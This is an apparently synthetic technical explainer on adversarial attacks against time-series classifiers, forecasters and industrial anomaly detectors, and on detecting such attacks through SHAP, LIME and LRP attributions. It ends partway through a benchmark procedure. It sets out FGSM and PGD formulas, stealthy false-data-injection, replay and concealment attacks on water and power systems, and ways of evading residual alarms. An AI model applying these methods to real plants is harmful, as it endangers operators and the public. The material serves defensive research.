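# Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Models with Explainable AI: SHAP, LIME and LRP Compared

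## Attacks on time-series models and the idea of detecting them through explanations

A time series is a list of measurements in time order, such as temperature readings, network traffic or a share's closing prices. Machine-learning models are used to classify time series, forecast their next values and detect anomalies in them, and a person who can alter the input can often cause the model to produce a wrong output. One proposed defence, explanation-based detection, uses attribution methods such as SHAP, LIME and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which score how much each part of an input contributed to a given output. It treats an unusual pattern of scores as a sign of tampering.

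Three kinds of model matter here. A classifier assigns a whole sequence to one of several classes. For example, a smartwatch can use a few seconds of motion readings to classify whether the wearer is walking or has fallen. A forecaster takes a window of recent values and returns the next ones, as when a utility predicts tomorrow's electricity demand from last week's. The window then slides forward one step and the model forecasts again. An anomaly detector learns how a process normally behaves and flags departures from that behavior. Many detectors work by reconstruction. They output an expected value for each sensor and raise an alarm when the reconstruction error, the gap between expected and observed values, passes a threshold. A water company could use such a detector to monitor its tank levels and pump states.

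### Perturbing a model's input

An adversarial perturbation is a change to a model's input, usually small, chosen to make the model err. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification*, Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues (2019) define an adversarial example for time series as an altered series that is within a distance ε of the original but receives a different label. In one of their examples, a network correctly identifies coffee beans as Robusta from a spectrograph curve, but labels them as the more expensive Arabica after a slight change to the curve.

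The simplest way to find such a change is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced for images:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

Here f is the model, y the correct answer and L the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. The gradient ∇ₓL gives the rate at which the loss changes as each reading rises. FGSM uses only the sign of this rate to raise or lower each reading by ε, whichever increases the loss, all in one step.

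Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such small changes can fool a model. Suppose a model's score is a weighted sum of n inputs and the weights have average size m. Moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the score by ε·m·n, so for a fixed limit ε, the shift grows with the length of the input. With 1,000 readings, weights averaging 0.1 and changes of 0.01, the score moves by 1. In experiments by Ismail Fawaz and colleagues, networks trained on short series were harder to fool, which fits this explanation.

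Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, round k of the attack computes

x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵏ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x⁽ᵏ⁾), y)) )

where α is a step size smaller than ε, and the projection Π pulls back any reading that has strayed more than ε from its original value. PGD usually starts from a random point within the limit. Without the random start it is the basic iterative method (BIM). Against a residual network, with ε set to 0.1, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues found that FGSM reduced accuracy by 43.2% on average over the 85 datasets of the UCR archive, a public collection of time series, and BIM by 56.89%.

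The same formulas apply to attacks on a forecaster, with mean squared error as the loss, but the attacker's goal is less clear-cut. When attacking a classifier, the attacker can stop at the smallest change that crosses the boundary between classes. As *Fre-CW* (2025) points out, a forecaster has no such boundary to mark a stopping point, and a larger change does more damage but also makes the altered series easier to notice. The aim may also be narrower than a bad forecast, since some of the attacks that *INTARG* (2026) reviews push a forecast steadily too high or too low.

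FGSM and PGD use the model's gradient, so the attacker needs access to the model's internals (white-box access). An attacker without it can train a substitute model and alter a series to fool that model, which often fools the target too. *Temporal Adversarial Attacks on Time Series and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2026), a preprint survey of 127 papers, scored the realism of the assumed attacker at an average of only 1.7 on a scale from 1 to 3, because most studies grant white-box access.

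### Falsifying the data of a physical process

Control engineers study a different attacker, who wants to damage a plant or steal from it and falsifies data so that nobody notices in time. The plant may not run a machine-learning model. *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (Teixeira, Shames and colleagues, 2012) mentions an attack that pumped water out of an irrigation system while corrupting the water-level measurements. The Stuxnet malware slowed nuclear centrifuges and replaced the sensor readings that would have revealed the change.

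In false data injection, the attacker alters sensor readings or commands as they travel between plant and controller. The usual defense is a monitor that predicts each reading from a model of the plant and raises an alarm when the residual, the difference between the actual and predicted readings, is too large. *Vulnerability Analysis of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy False Data Injection Attacks* (2023) describes how an attacker on a power grid can avoid triggering this alarm. Without noise, the readings are z = Hx, where x is the state of the grid and H is the matrix that links state to readings. If the attacker adds Hc, the operator receives H(x + c), the same readings the grid would produce in state x + c. The operator's estimate of the state is then wrong by c, but the residual does not change. A constant offset of this kind fails in a system with its own dynamics, where the false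 data must change over time to stay hidden.

Researchers use the term "false data injection" differently. *A Survey on Cyber-Resilience Approaches for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) treats false data injection and stealth attacks as the same thing. For dynamic systems, *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2012) reserves the term for falsified outputs that hide an unstable motion of the plant. Others apply it to any false signal, hidden or not.

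A replay attack requires less skill. Teixeira and colleagues note that the attacker doesn't need to know how the system works, only to be able to read and overwrite its data. The attacker records readings while the plant runs normally and plays them back during the sabotage. In a simulation in *Stealthy Cyber-Attacks on Vehicle Lateral Dynamics* (2026), the attacker records a car's outputs for ten seconds, then repeats them to the control unit while injecting a false steering signal. The control unit receives normal-looking readings while the car's real motion departs from them.

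The two lines of research meet where a learned anomaly detector guards the plant. Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, studied an attacker who has already disturbed a water system and now has to hide the disturbance from the detector. The attacker looks for changes δ to the n readings that minimise

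(1/n) Σ (x̂ᵢ − (xᵢ + δᵢ))²

where x̂ᵢ is the detector's reconstruction of reading i. FGSM drives a model's error up. This attack drives the error down, because a low reconstruction error keeps the alarm silent, and it has to do so within milliseconds, before the next reading is due. Plain replay did badly in the same study. When the attacker controlled less than 95% of the readings, replay increased the number of alarms, since the recorded values no longer fitted the live ones beside them.

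Papers on industrial security often discuss FGSM attacks and physical sabotage together as evasion, although they leave different traces. An FGSM attack on a heart recording makes the model mislabel it without affecting the patient's heartbeat. Sabotage in a waterworks makes the water itself behave abnormally, and a detector may be reacting to that physical disturbance. Detecting sabotage therefore does not show that a method would also detect an FGSM attack.

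### What makes an attack on a sequence stealthy

A stealthy attack looks normal to the people or monitors that might stop it. The oldest criterion for stealth is small amplitude. In FGSM and PGD, ε caps the largest change to any single reading, while other attacks cap the total size of the change. An attacker can also change only a few time steps. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (Su, Bao and Zhang, 2026) describes an earlier attack, AAIM, which computes a perturbation for the whole window, masks time steps to measure how much each one matters, and keeps the perturbation only at the most important ones. The masking is a crude form of attribution, so attackers were already using the kind of information that explanation-based detection depends on.

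In an industrial plant, the main limit on an attacker is often the number of sensors they can falsify. An intruder who takes over one controller can falsify only the sensors connected to it, so Erba and colleagues restrict how many readings the attacker may alter.

The frequency of the perturbation also matters. FGSM moves every reading up or down by exactly ε, so a run of readings with the same gradient sign shifts together and appears as a step in a plot. Gu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification*, consider such slow shifts the most visible part of an attack. Their method filters them out and concentrates the change on a shapelet, the short stretch of the series that best separates one class from the others. It achieved success rates comparable to existing attacks with perturbations about 17.4% smaller. A rival method,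 SGM, smooths the perturbation instead. Neither approach seems likely to suit every series. Fast jitter may go unnoticed in a noisy heart trace, but the level of a large tank cannot change that quickly, so even a simple filter would catch the jitter there.

Most of these limits come from research on images, where they have a clear meaning. Mądry and colleagues chose their set of allowed changes to capture whether two pictures look alike, and in a well-known demonstration by Goodfellow and colleagues, ε matched the smallest step that an 8-bit image can store. The same number means little for a pressure sensor unless we know how the data were scaled and how noisy the instrument is. Small changes are also easier to see in a curve. Gu and colleagues observe that one displaced point in a series makes a spike, whereas one altered pixel in a photograph goes unnoticed.

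Belkhouja (2024) argues in *New Directions in Robust Time-Series Machine Learning* that the usual norms do not measure similarity between time series. They compare two series step by step, so they can place a gesture far from the same gesture started a moment later. A series within the permitted distance may also belong to a different class from the original, in which case the model's new answer is correct and the attack has failed. Belkhouja's alternatives include dynamic time warping, which aligns two series before comparing them.

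*Analysis of Transferable Adversarial Evasion Attack Detection in IoT and Industrial ADS* (Meskini, Alcaraz and colleagues, 2025) uses vehicle-charging records and room-sensor data, but still applies a visual standard from image research. It describes perturbations above ε = 0.3 as usually not stealthy because the human eye can perceive them. The study also keeps altered values within valid ranges and leaves categorical features unchanged, which are more relevant constraints for such data. Real signals must also stay continuous and be consistent with readings from neighbouring sensors.

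Attacks on forecasting models face a constraint that attacks on single images do not. Input windows overlap, so a reading taken at noon appears in every window that covers noon. An attack that treats each window separately, as PGD normally does, gives that reading a different false value in each one. But the record can hold only one value, and the attacker cannot change it later. Su and colleagues therefore require a single perturbation for each time stamp. Attacks that ignore this rule may succeed on a benchmark but be impossible to carry out in practice.

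### Explanations as evidence of tampering

If an attack leaves the input looking normal, a defender can still examine how the model used it. The hypothesis is that an attack which changes the model's decision also changes the reasons for it. Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019) tested this on images in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*. They computed SHAP values for the internal layers of a classifier and trained a second network to separate normal from adversarial inputs by those values. The same argument applies to time series, where a classifier might label a stretch of network traffic harmless because of certain features at certain moments. To get that label for a malicious stretch while barely altering it, an attacker has to make the model use other readings or weigh the same ones differently. The attributions should then differ from those that normally accompany the label.

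*Detecting adversarial evasion in deep learning intrusion detection systems using explainable AI* applies the idea to windows of network traffic, with explanation drift as a secondary signal of attack. Drift is the average absolute difference between two attribution vectors,

(1/n) Σ |φᵢ(x′) − φᵢ(x)|

where φᵢ is the score of input i. In the laboratory both the clean input x and its attacked version x′ are at hand. A monitor in service receives only one of them and cannot know which, so it needs a stand-in for the missing vector, such as a profile of attributions from clean data.

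The hypothesis can fail in several ways. Attributions also shift when traffic habits change or a sensor ages, so a monitor would raise false alarms. An attacker who knows about the defence can try to keep the attributions stable while changing the decision. A forecast can drift by a few per cent without an abrupt change in its attributions. Complete replay is the hardest case, because the model receives genuine readings from a normal day and correctly classifies them as normal. The attributions should then be normal too, so the hypothesis gives no reason to expect a signal.

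Attributions can serve three tasks, which papers sometimes conflate: detecting whether an input has been attacked, localising the sensor, actuator or time span that the attacker tampered with, and explaining to a person why the detector raised an alarm. Suppose an intruder falsifies the command to a pump and the tank behind it overfills. The detector raises an alarm because of the tank level, and the attribution points to the level sensor. Detection has succeeded and the explanation is accurate, since the detector did rely on the level, but localisation has failed because the tampering was at the pump. An engineer might still find the pump from there, but only a test with engineers could establish that. An attack can also disturb the attributions themselves. Rajhans and Khawarey (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, note that security analysts use SHAP explanations to triage alerts,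 so such an attack can mislead the analyst as well as the model.

### Measures of detection

Four measures recur in tests of detection. Recall, or detection rate, is the share of attacked cases that the detector flags. Specificity is the share of unattacked cases that it leaves alone. Precision is the share of its alarms that are real attacks. In counts of true and false positives and negatives:

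- recall = TP / (TP + FN)
- specificity = TN / (TN + FP)
- precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Precision depends heavily on how common attacks are. If 100 of 10,000 windows of sensor data are attacked, a detector with a recall of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98 flags 90 attacked windows and 198 clean ones. Its precision is about 0.31, so more than two in three alarms are false. On a test set with 100 attacked and 100 clean windows, the same detector has a precision of about 0.98. Many experiments use a far higher proportion of attacks than any real network or plant would see, so their precision figures are higher than the detector would achieve in practice.

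Recall and specificity depend on the threshold at which the detector raises an alarm. ROC-AUC avoids the need to choose a threshold by averaging over all of them. It is the probability that the detector scores a random attacked case higher than a random unattacked one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. A detector with a high ROC-AUC may still be unusable when attacks are rare, because operators can then tolerate only a very low false alarm rate, and the average includes many thresholds that would exceed it.

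## How SHAP, LIME and LRP explain a time-series prediction

The strengths and weaknesses of an explanation-based detector depend on the method that computes its attributions. SHAP and LIME, in their general forms, alter the input, query the model and compare the outputs. LRP works backwards through the layers of a neural network and needs the network's weights and internal activations. In *Explainable AI for Time Series Classification*, Theissler, Spinnato and colleagues (2022) call methods like LIME model-agnostic because they can explain any classifier. They call a method model-specific if it only works for one family of models.

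### SHAP

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides the payoff of a joint effort among the players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used it to define SHAP. The players are the model's inputs, such as the time steps of a series, and the payoff is the model's output. For input i out of n, the attribution is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

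The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs. |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the model's expected output when it has only those inputs. The factor in front is the probability that exactly the inputs in S come before i when all the inputs are added in random order. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in the expected output when input i is added.

Suppose an alarm model outputs 1 when the pressure is high while a valve is closed, and 0 otherwise. Adding the pressure reading first leaves the output at 0, while adding it after the valve state raises the output from 0 to 1. The pressure reading's Shapley value is the average of these two changes, 0.5, and the valve's is the same.

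SHAP's attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its base value, the output expected when all inputs are absent. Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values combine this property with two others: an absent input scores zero, and an input's score cannot fall if the model changes so that the input contributes more. The proof applies to a given value function v, so two programs that fill in absent inputs differently can both have all three properties and still return different scores for the same prediction.

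With n inputs there are 2ⁿ sets to evaluate. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that the exact calculation is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm avoids this kind of growth for models in general. Lundberg and Lee's main workaround, Kernel SHAP, turns the problem into a regression:

1. Draw a random vector z of ones and zeros, one entry per input. A one keeps the input's real value and a zero replaces it with a background value, usually from the training data.
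2. Query the model on the altered series and record the output.
3. After many draws, fit the linear function φ₀ + Σ φᵢzᵢ to the outputs by least squares, giving each draw the weight

π(z) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, |z|) · |z| · (n − |z|) ]

Here |z| is the number of inputs kept and C(n, |z|) is the number of ways to choose that many. The fitted coefficients are exactly the Shapley values if all 2ⁿ vectors are used, and estimates that vary from run to run if only a sample is used. The weights are largest for vectors that keep or replace almost all the inputs. With ten inputs, a vector that keeps only one has a weight of 0.1, which is 70 times the weight of a vector that keeps five.

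Faster approximations for neural networks use gradients. GradientSHAP picks a random background series and a random point on the straight line between it and the real input. It computes the gradient of the output at that point, multiplies it by the difference between input and background, and averages over many such draws. One backward pass gives the gradient for every time step, so the number of passes doesn't have to grow with the length of the series. Deep SHAP builds on DeepLIFT, a method that compares each neuron's activation with its value for a reference input and passes the differences back through the layers. According to Lundberg and Lee, DeepLIFT approximates SHAP values on the assumption that the inputs are independent and the network is linear, but the readings in a sensor stream depend on each other and deep networks are nonlinear.

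"SHAP" in a detection paper can refer to quite different algorithms. *Robust explainer recommendation for time series classification* lists GradientSHAP with the gradient-based methods, but groups SHAP itself with LIME among the methods that perturb the input. Results for one SHAP algorithm may not hold for another.

### LIME

LIME rests on the idea that a simple function can approximate a complicated model in the neighbourhood of one input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, first divide the input into pieces that a person can recognise, such as words in a text or patches of an image. For a time series, the pieces are usually segments. LIME then makes N copies of the input with a random selection of pieces switched off, queries the model on each copy, and fits a linear model g that minimises

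Σ π(z) · ( f(z) − g(z′) )² + Ω(g)

where f is the original model, z is an altered copy, z′ is its list of ones and zeros, and Ω is a penalty on complexity. The weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D between the copy and the original x grows. In the published algorithm, a first regression selects the K most useful pieces and a second one fits their coefficients, which are the attributions. All other pieces score zero.

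LIME works much like Kernel SHAP. Both fit a linear function to the model's outputs on altered copies of the time series, but LIME gives little weight to copies with most pieces switched off, whereas Kernel SHAP weights them as heavily as copies that are almost intact. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's usual settings do not recover the Shapley values, so its coefficients need not add up to the model's output.

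The user has to choose σ, N and K. With a large σ, the explanation covers the model's behavior over a wide region, while a small σ leaves few copies with much weight. The limit K can also make attributions jump, because a piece that is barely selected in one run may be left out of the next, where its attribution becomes zero. Ribeiro and colleagues consider LIME fairly robust to sampling noise because of the distance weights, but two runs on the same series will still differ somewhat. A defender has to measure that difference before treating explanation drift as a sign of attack.

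According to "Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is strongly non-linear even close to the input. LIME can report how well its linear model fits the sampled outputs, and researchers who use LIME for attack detection could publish this figure without further computation.

Another version of LIME, common for tables of numbers, adds random noise to the readings instead of switching them off, and fits the line to the noisy values. Each coefficient is then a slope, the change in the score per unit of change in a reading, whereas in the on/off version it is the effect of having the reading at all. Whether LIME registers an attack can depend on which version is used.

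### LRP

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the network's output score and distributes it backwards, layer by layer, until it reaches the inputs. The version that Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, use for weighted sums is the ε-rule:

Rⱼ = Σₖ [ aⱼwⱼₖ / ( sₖ + ε · sign(sₖ) ) ] · Rₖ

Rₖ is the relevance of neuron k in the upper layer, aⱼ is the activation of neuron j in the layer below, wⱼₖ is the weight between them, and sₖ is the total input to neuron k. The ε here keeps the denominator away from zero and is unrelated to the size of a perturbation. If a neuron with relevance 2 receives an input of 3 from one neuron and 1 from another, it passes 1.5 back to the first and 0.5 to the second.

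Because each neuron passes on the relevance it receives, the input scores add up to the output, except for the relevance absorbed by the network's biases (the constants in its sums) and by the term ε. The ε term absorbs the most where large positive and negative contributions cancel.

Other LRP rules treat positive and negative contributions differently. The α₁β₀ rule, common in image networks, produces no negative scores, while the ε-rule keeps the sign. Losing the sign would be a drawback in a detector, because if an attack turned a reading's contribution from positive to negative, its score would only drop to zero.

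A ReLU unit passes on a positive sum and outputs zero otherwise. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) notes that in networks built from these units, as ε approaches 0, the ε-rule gives the same scores as multiplying each input by its gradient.

Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), a common choice for sensor data, need an extra rule. An LSTM reads a series one step at a time and keeps a memory, which it updates as

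cₜ = iₜ · zₜ + fₜ · cₜ₋₁

where cₜ is the memory after step t and zₜ is the new signal. The input gate iₜ and the forget gate fₜ lie between 0 and 1 and control how much of the new signal enters and how much of the old memory remains. The ε-rule divides relevance among the terms of a sum, but here a gate and a signal are multiplied together. Arras and colleagues give all of the relevance to the signal:

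R(gate) = 0, R(signal) = R(product)

*XNAP* (2020), which applies LRP to predictions of the next step in a business process, explains that the gate receives no relevance because it already had its effect in the forward pass, when it determined how much of the signal got through. Arras and colleagues also derived the rule from a Taylor expansion and compared it with alternatives. When they deleted the most relevant words from film reviews, this rule was among the best at finding words that supported the LSTM's classification. Rules that split the relevance between gate and signal did little better than random deletion.

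The rule can make attacks harder to detect. Suppose a falsified reading closes the forget gate, so the network loses its memory of an earlier pressure surge and makes the wrong decision. The rule assigns the reading no relevance for this, even though it caused the error. Arras and colleagues propose modified LSTMs whose gates have no direct connection to the input. This would remove the problem, but the defender would have to train a new model.

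Relevance also fades with distance, because every forget gate it passes through on the way back to an earlier step multiplies it by the gate's value. With forget gates at 0.9, a signal from 20 steps earlier keeps about 12% of its weight, and one from 50 steps earlier about 0.5%. This is faithful to the model, whose memory fades by the same amount, but it means that an early time step can have low relevance even if someone tampered with it.

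### A worked example

For example, a linear model might score four consecutive readings with the weights (2, −1, 0.5, −0.5) and raise an alarm if the score is above 0. The readings (0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2) give a score of 0.6. To silence the alarm, an attacker uses FGSM with a step of 0.2, which lowers the readings with positive weights and raises those with negative weights. The new readings (0.3, 0.6, 0.0, 0.4) give a score of −0.2.

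For a linear model with a baseline of 0, the SHAP value of a reading is the reading multiplied by its weight. Basic LRP gives the same numbers, since the model is a single weighted sum with no bias. LIME with each reading as its own on/off segment also recovers them if it makes enough copies and its complexity penalty removes no segments. LIME on raw values instead recovers the model's weights.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Score |
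|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean reading | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Attacked reading | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| SHAP, LRP and on/off LIME, clean | 1.0 | −0.4 | 0.1 | −0.1 | |
| SHAP, LRP and on/off LIME, attacked | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.2 | |
| Raw-value LIME, clean | 2 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | |
| Raw-value LIME, attacked | 2 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | |

The explanation drift for SHAP, LRP and on/off LIME is (0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1)/4 = 0.2. It is zero for raw-value LIME because the attack changed the readings but not the model's slopes. A study that reports no drift for LIME may have used the raw-value version.

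Harmless noise can also produce a drift of 0.2. Suppose it moves the four readings by +0.2, +0.2, −0.2 and −0.2. The score rises from 0.6 to 0.8 and the alarm still sounds, but the drift is again 0.2. The formula doesn't use the signs of the changes, which distinguish FGSM from noise of the same size. In a linear model, the attributions are also just the readings multiplied by constants, so a detector could use the readings directly without losing any information.

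*Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (Vielhaben et al., 2023) notes that LRP and two gradient-based methods give identical attributions for linear models. In deep networks the methods can disagree, because the effect of one reading depends on the others. For example, a single ReLU unit that computes max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) outputs 1 when both readings are 1. SHAP gives each reading 0.5, since neither produces any output without the other. Basic LRP gives each reading 1 and the bias −1. LIME, fitted on raw values close to the input, gives each reading a slope of about 1.

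An attack that lowers the readings to 0.4 and 0.5 switches the unit off. The slopes around the new point are zero, so even raw-value LIME's explanation changes. A deep network has thousands of such units, and an attack that switches some of them on or off changes both the readings and how the network uses them. Explanation-based detection depends on such changes, and how strongly they appear varies by method. SHAP queries the network on mixtures of real and background values that may be far from the actual input, while LRP uses only the activations that the actual input produced.

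### Access, cost and randomness

| Method | Access to the model | Work for one explanation | Source of randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | Queries only | One query per sampled combination and background series | Sampled combinations, choice of background |
| GradientSHAP | Gradients | One backward pass per random draw | Random draws, choice of background |
| Deep SHAP | Full internals | A backward pass for each background series | Choice of background |
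| LIME | Queries only | N queries | Sampled copies |
| LRP | Full internals | One forward and one backward pass | None |

A company that buys a detector without access to its internals may only be able to use Kernel SHAP or LIME, which need more computation than the other methods. With 1,000 sampled combinations and 100 background series, Kernel SHAP needs 100,000 model evaluations for a single prediction. The number of evaluations rises in proportion to the size of the background set, so Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues (2025) used a single background series in *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification*. In 2016, LIME with 5,000 perturbed copies took Ribeiro and colleagues under three seconds for a random forest on a laptop and about ten minutes for a large image network. Hardware is faster now, but LIME still needs the same number of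 queries.

How often a defender has to compute attributions depends on the task. A method that explains alarms to an operator only has to run when an alarm sounds. A successful evasion attack raises no alarm, so a defender who wants to catch it from attributions has to explain every window. In a plant that records its sensors once a second, this leaves little time for each window. LRP can keep up far more easily than Kernel SHAP. It also returns the same scores for the same input, so any drift in its scores comes from the input.

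### Removing a time step

Most models cannot run on a series with a gap, so SHAP and LIME "remove" a time step by replacing its value. Mujkanovic, Doskoč and colleagues (2020), in *timeXplain*, a framework that adapts SHAP to time series, describe six replacements:

- zero
- the average value at the same time step across a reference set of series
- the average over all time steps and series in the set
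- random noise around the average for that time step
- random noise around the overall average
- the matching stretch of another real series

The choice of replacement value affects what the scores mean. Zero is neutral if the data are standardised to an average of zero, but in raw tank levels it means an empty tank. If the replacement comes from another real series, the scores describe how the model distinguishes the two series. If the two are alike, the scores provide little information, so Mujkanovic and colleagues average over ten such series. In the tests by Papadeas and colleagues, zero and the training average usually performed about equally well, and the average was sometimes better.

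LRP also has a baseline, though users don't set it. Lundberg and Lee describe LRP as DeepLIFT with all reference activations fixed at zero. An attacker who forces a reading to zero therefore removes its attribution. In the worked example, this lowered the third reading's score from 0.1 to 0.0. With a baseline of 0.2 for every reading, SHAP would instead have changed the score from 0.0 to −0.1, so only the falsified reading would have had a nonzero attribution. The drift is 0.2 with either baseline, because in a linear model the baseline cancels out when one attribution vector is subtracted from the other. It may not cancel out in a deep network, so a detector should use the same baseline for every window, including the clean data used to establish what normal attributions look like.

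Replacing a single value can also create a sequence that the process could never produce. Suppose a room's temperature reads 20.1, 20.2 and 20.3 degrees. If 5 degrees replaces the middle value, the model's output may change because of the sudden drop rather than the missing reading. *Interpretable manifold learning for T-wave alternans assessment with electrocardiographic imaging* argues that ordinary SHAP is unsuitable for heart signals, partly because it breaks up their temporal coherence. *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* raises a similar objection for forecasting models. This is a problem for attack detection because the detector would rely on the model's responses to hundreds of artificial series to determine whether the original is genuine.

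Neighbouring readings tend to carry the same information, and there are two defensible ways to divide the credit between them. Suppose a model outputs 2x₁ and ignores x₂, and the two readings are always equal and average zero. If both are now 1, the output is 2. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the expected output given the known inputs, so each reading gets 1, because knowing either one reveals the other. In practice, Kernel SHAP assumes the inputs are independent, which gives 2 to the first reading and nothing to the second. This better reflects what the model computes. Sharing the credit describes what can be learned about the output from each reading, but it can assign relevance to a sensor the model ignores.

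### Grouping time steps

Treating a stretch of readings as one input leaves far fewer combinations to evaluate. A series of 1,000 steps has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 302 digits. The same series divided into 20 segments of 50 steps has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. Kernel SHAP would normally still sample from these, but a sample of 1,000 covers a far larger share of them. Grouping also makes the altered series more realistic, because jumps occur only at the edges of segments.

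timeXplain cuts the series into slices of nearly equal length. In their experiments, Mujkanovic and colleagues used one slice for every five time steps, up to a maximum of 30, and queried the model on 1,000 random combinations. They warn against both extremes. With too few slices, several meaningful peaks share one score. With too many, the regression has too few samples per slice and fits noise.

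WindowSHAP also divides the series into windows. According to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series* (2025), its dynamic version uses wide windows where little of importance happens and narrow ones around critical events. The review gives the example of a model that predicts whether a country will default on its debt, where windows of different lengths can show whether the model responded to a year of slow decline or to a shock in the last week.

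In *ShaTS*, Franco de la Peña, Perales Gómez and Fernández Maimó (2025) group the inputs by moment, by sensor or by stage of the industrial process before they compute any Shapley values. They tested the method on data from a water-treatment plant, where each window covers ten moments and 69 columns of data, or 690 inputs. An exact calculation requires 2 to the power of (groups − 1) combinations for each group's score. That is 512 for the ten moments and 32 for the plant's six stages, but almost nine trillion for its 44 active sensors and actuators, so grouping by sensor still requires sampling. Grouping by sensor also keeps together the columns of ones and zeros that record the state of a pump or valve. Replacing those columns one at a time could produce a pump that is both on and off.

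Many earlier systems computed a score for every input and added the scores up afterwards. *SHAP value-based ERP analysis (SHERPA)*, a study of brain recordings, used a gradient version of SHAP to score 768 time points, then grouped the scores into 40-millisecond windows. Grouping the inputs before scoring them can give a different result. For example, an alarm might sound only if sensor A is high at two successive moments and sensor B is high at the second. Each of the three readings has a Shapley value of 1/3, so adding the scores up afterwards gives sensor A 2/3 and sensor B 1/3. If the two readings from sensor A are grouped before scoring, each sensor gets 1/2. Both results are correct Shapley values, but an engineer comparing two tools might think the tools give conflicting results about where to look.

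Grouping time steps into segments hides differences between the readings in a segment. In the worked example, the third and fourth readings contribute 0.1 and −0.1 to the clean score. Grouped into one segment, they score 0, as if the model had not used them. Similarly, an attack on two time steps in a 50-step segment changes only the score of the whole segment. At one reading per second, that score narrows the search to less than a minute, which may be enough for a plant operator but not for a forensic analyst who wants to know which reading was altered first.

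Papadeas and colleagues convert segment scores into scores for single time steps by dividing each score by the segment's length. Giving every step the full score would count a 50-step segment 50 times. They also compared eight ways of choosing the boundaries and found that equal-length segments were usually the best choice, though the number of segments mattered more than the method. Equal-length segments are also better for attack detection, because an attack can move boundaries that depend on the data, and the attributions before and after it then refer to different stretches of time.

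### Relevance in the frequency domain

Some models rely on frequencies in a series rather than on particular moments. If a network recognises a faulty motor by its hum, relevance may be spread almost evenly over thousands of time steps, so the scores give a person or a detector little useful information. timeXplain can handle such cases by filtering out random combinations of frequency bands and querying the model on each filtered series. Vielhaben and colleagues developed DFT-LRP, a method that needs less computation and converts finished LRP scores into scores for frequencies.

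The method uses the discrete Fourier transform (DFT), which rewrites a series as a sum of waves. Vielhaben and colleagues place an extra layer in front of the network that adds the waves together to recover the original series. The layer leaves the network's output unchanged and needs no training, but it lets LRP take one more step back. If cₖₙ is the height of wave k at time step n, so that xₙ = Σₖ cₖₙ, then the relevance of wave k is

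Rₖ = Σₙ ( cₖₙ / xₙ ) · Rₙ

Each time step thus distributes its relevance among the waves in proportion to what they contribute to its value. The total stays the same.

Vielhaben and colleagues tested this on artificial signals, using a network trained to detect any combination of four frequencies. The relevance was spread almost evenly over time, but when it was calculated for each frequency, 94% of the positive relevance fell on the frequencies that determined the correct answer. That share was 80% when the signals were noisy. A short-time version, which shows when each frequency mattered, was less precise because a short window cannot separate similar frequencies. The share fell to 36% with windows a tenth as long as the signal.

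The method also exposed a flaw in a heartbeat classifier with 95.3% accuracy. In the time domain, relevance seemed to fall on the sharp spike of the heartbeat, where a cardiologist would also look. But in 44.3% of the test recordings, the most relevant frequency was zero, which represents the signal's average level.

When checking for attacks, relevance scores over frequency could complement scores over time. FGSM can leave step-like shifts in a series, which add low-frequency waves. If the network responds to those waves, DFT-LRP should move relevance to their frequencies. However, Vielhaben and colleagues designed the method to uncover flawed models, and a change in frequency content may be just as easy to find in the signal itself. DFT-LRP also processes each sensor separately and cannot reveal interactions between sensors. It is therefore poorly suited to partial replay, where only the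 mismatch between recorded and live readings reveals the attack.

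## Benchmark tests of faithfulness on time series

Explanation-based detection assumes that attributions are faithful, meaning that they match what the model relies on. Nobody knows the correct attributions for a real heartbeat or engine recording, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly, by altering the time steps that a method ranks highest and measuring how much the model's performance drops.

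### The perturbation test

Schlegel, Arnout and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of XAI Methods on Time Series*, adapted this test from images to time-series classifiers:

1. Train a classifier and measure its accuracy on a test set.
2. Compute attributions for every series in the test set.
3. In each series, alter the time steps whose scores exceed a threshold, such as the 90th percentile.
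4. Run the model on the altered series and measure its accuracy again.
5. Repeat with the same number of randomly chosen steps.

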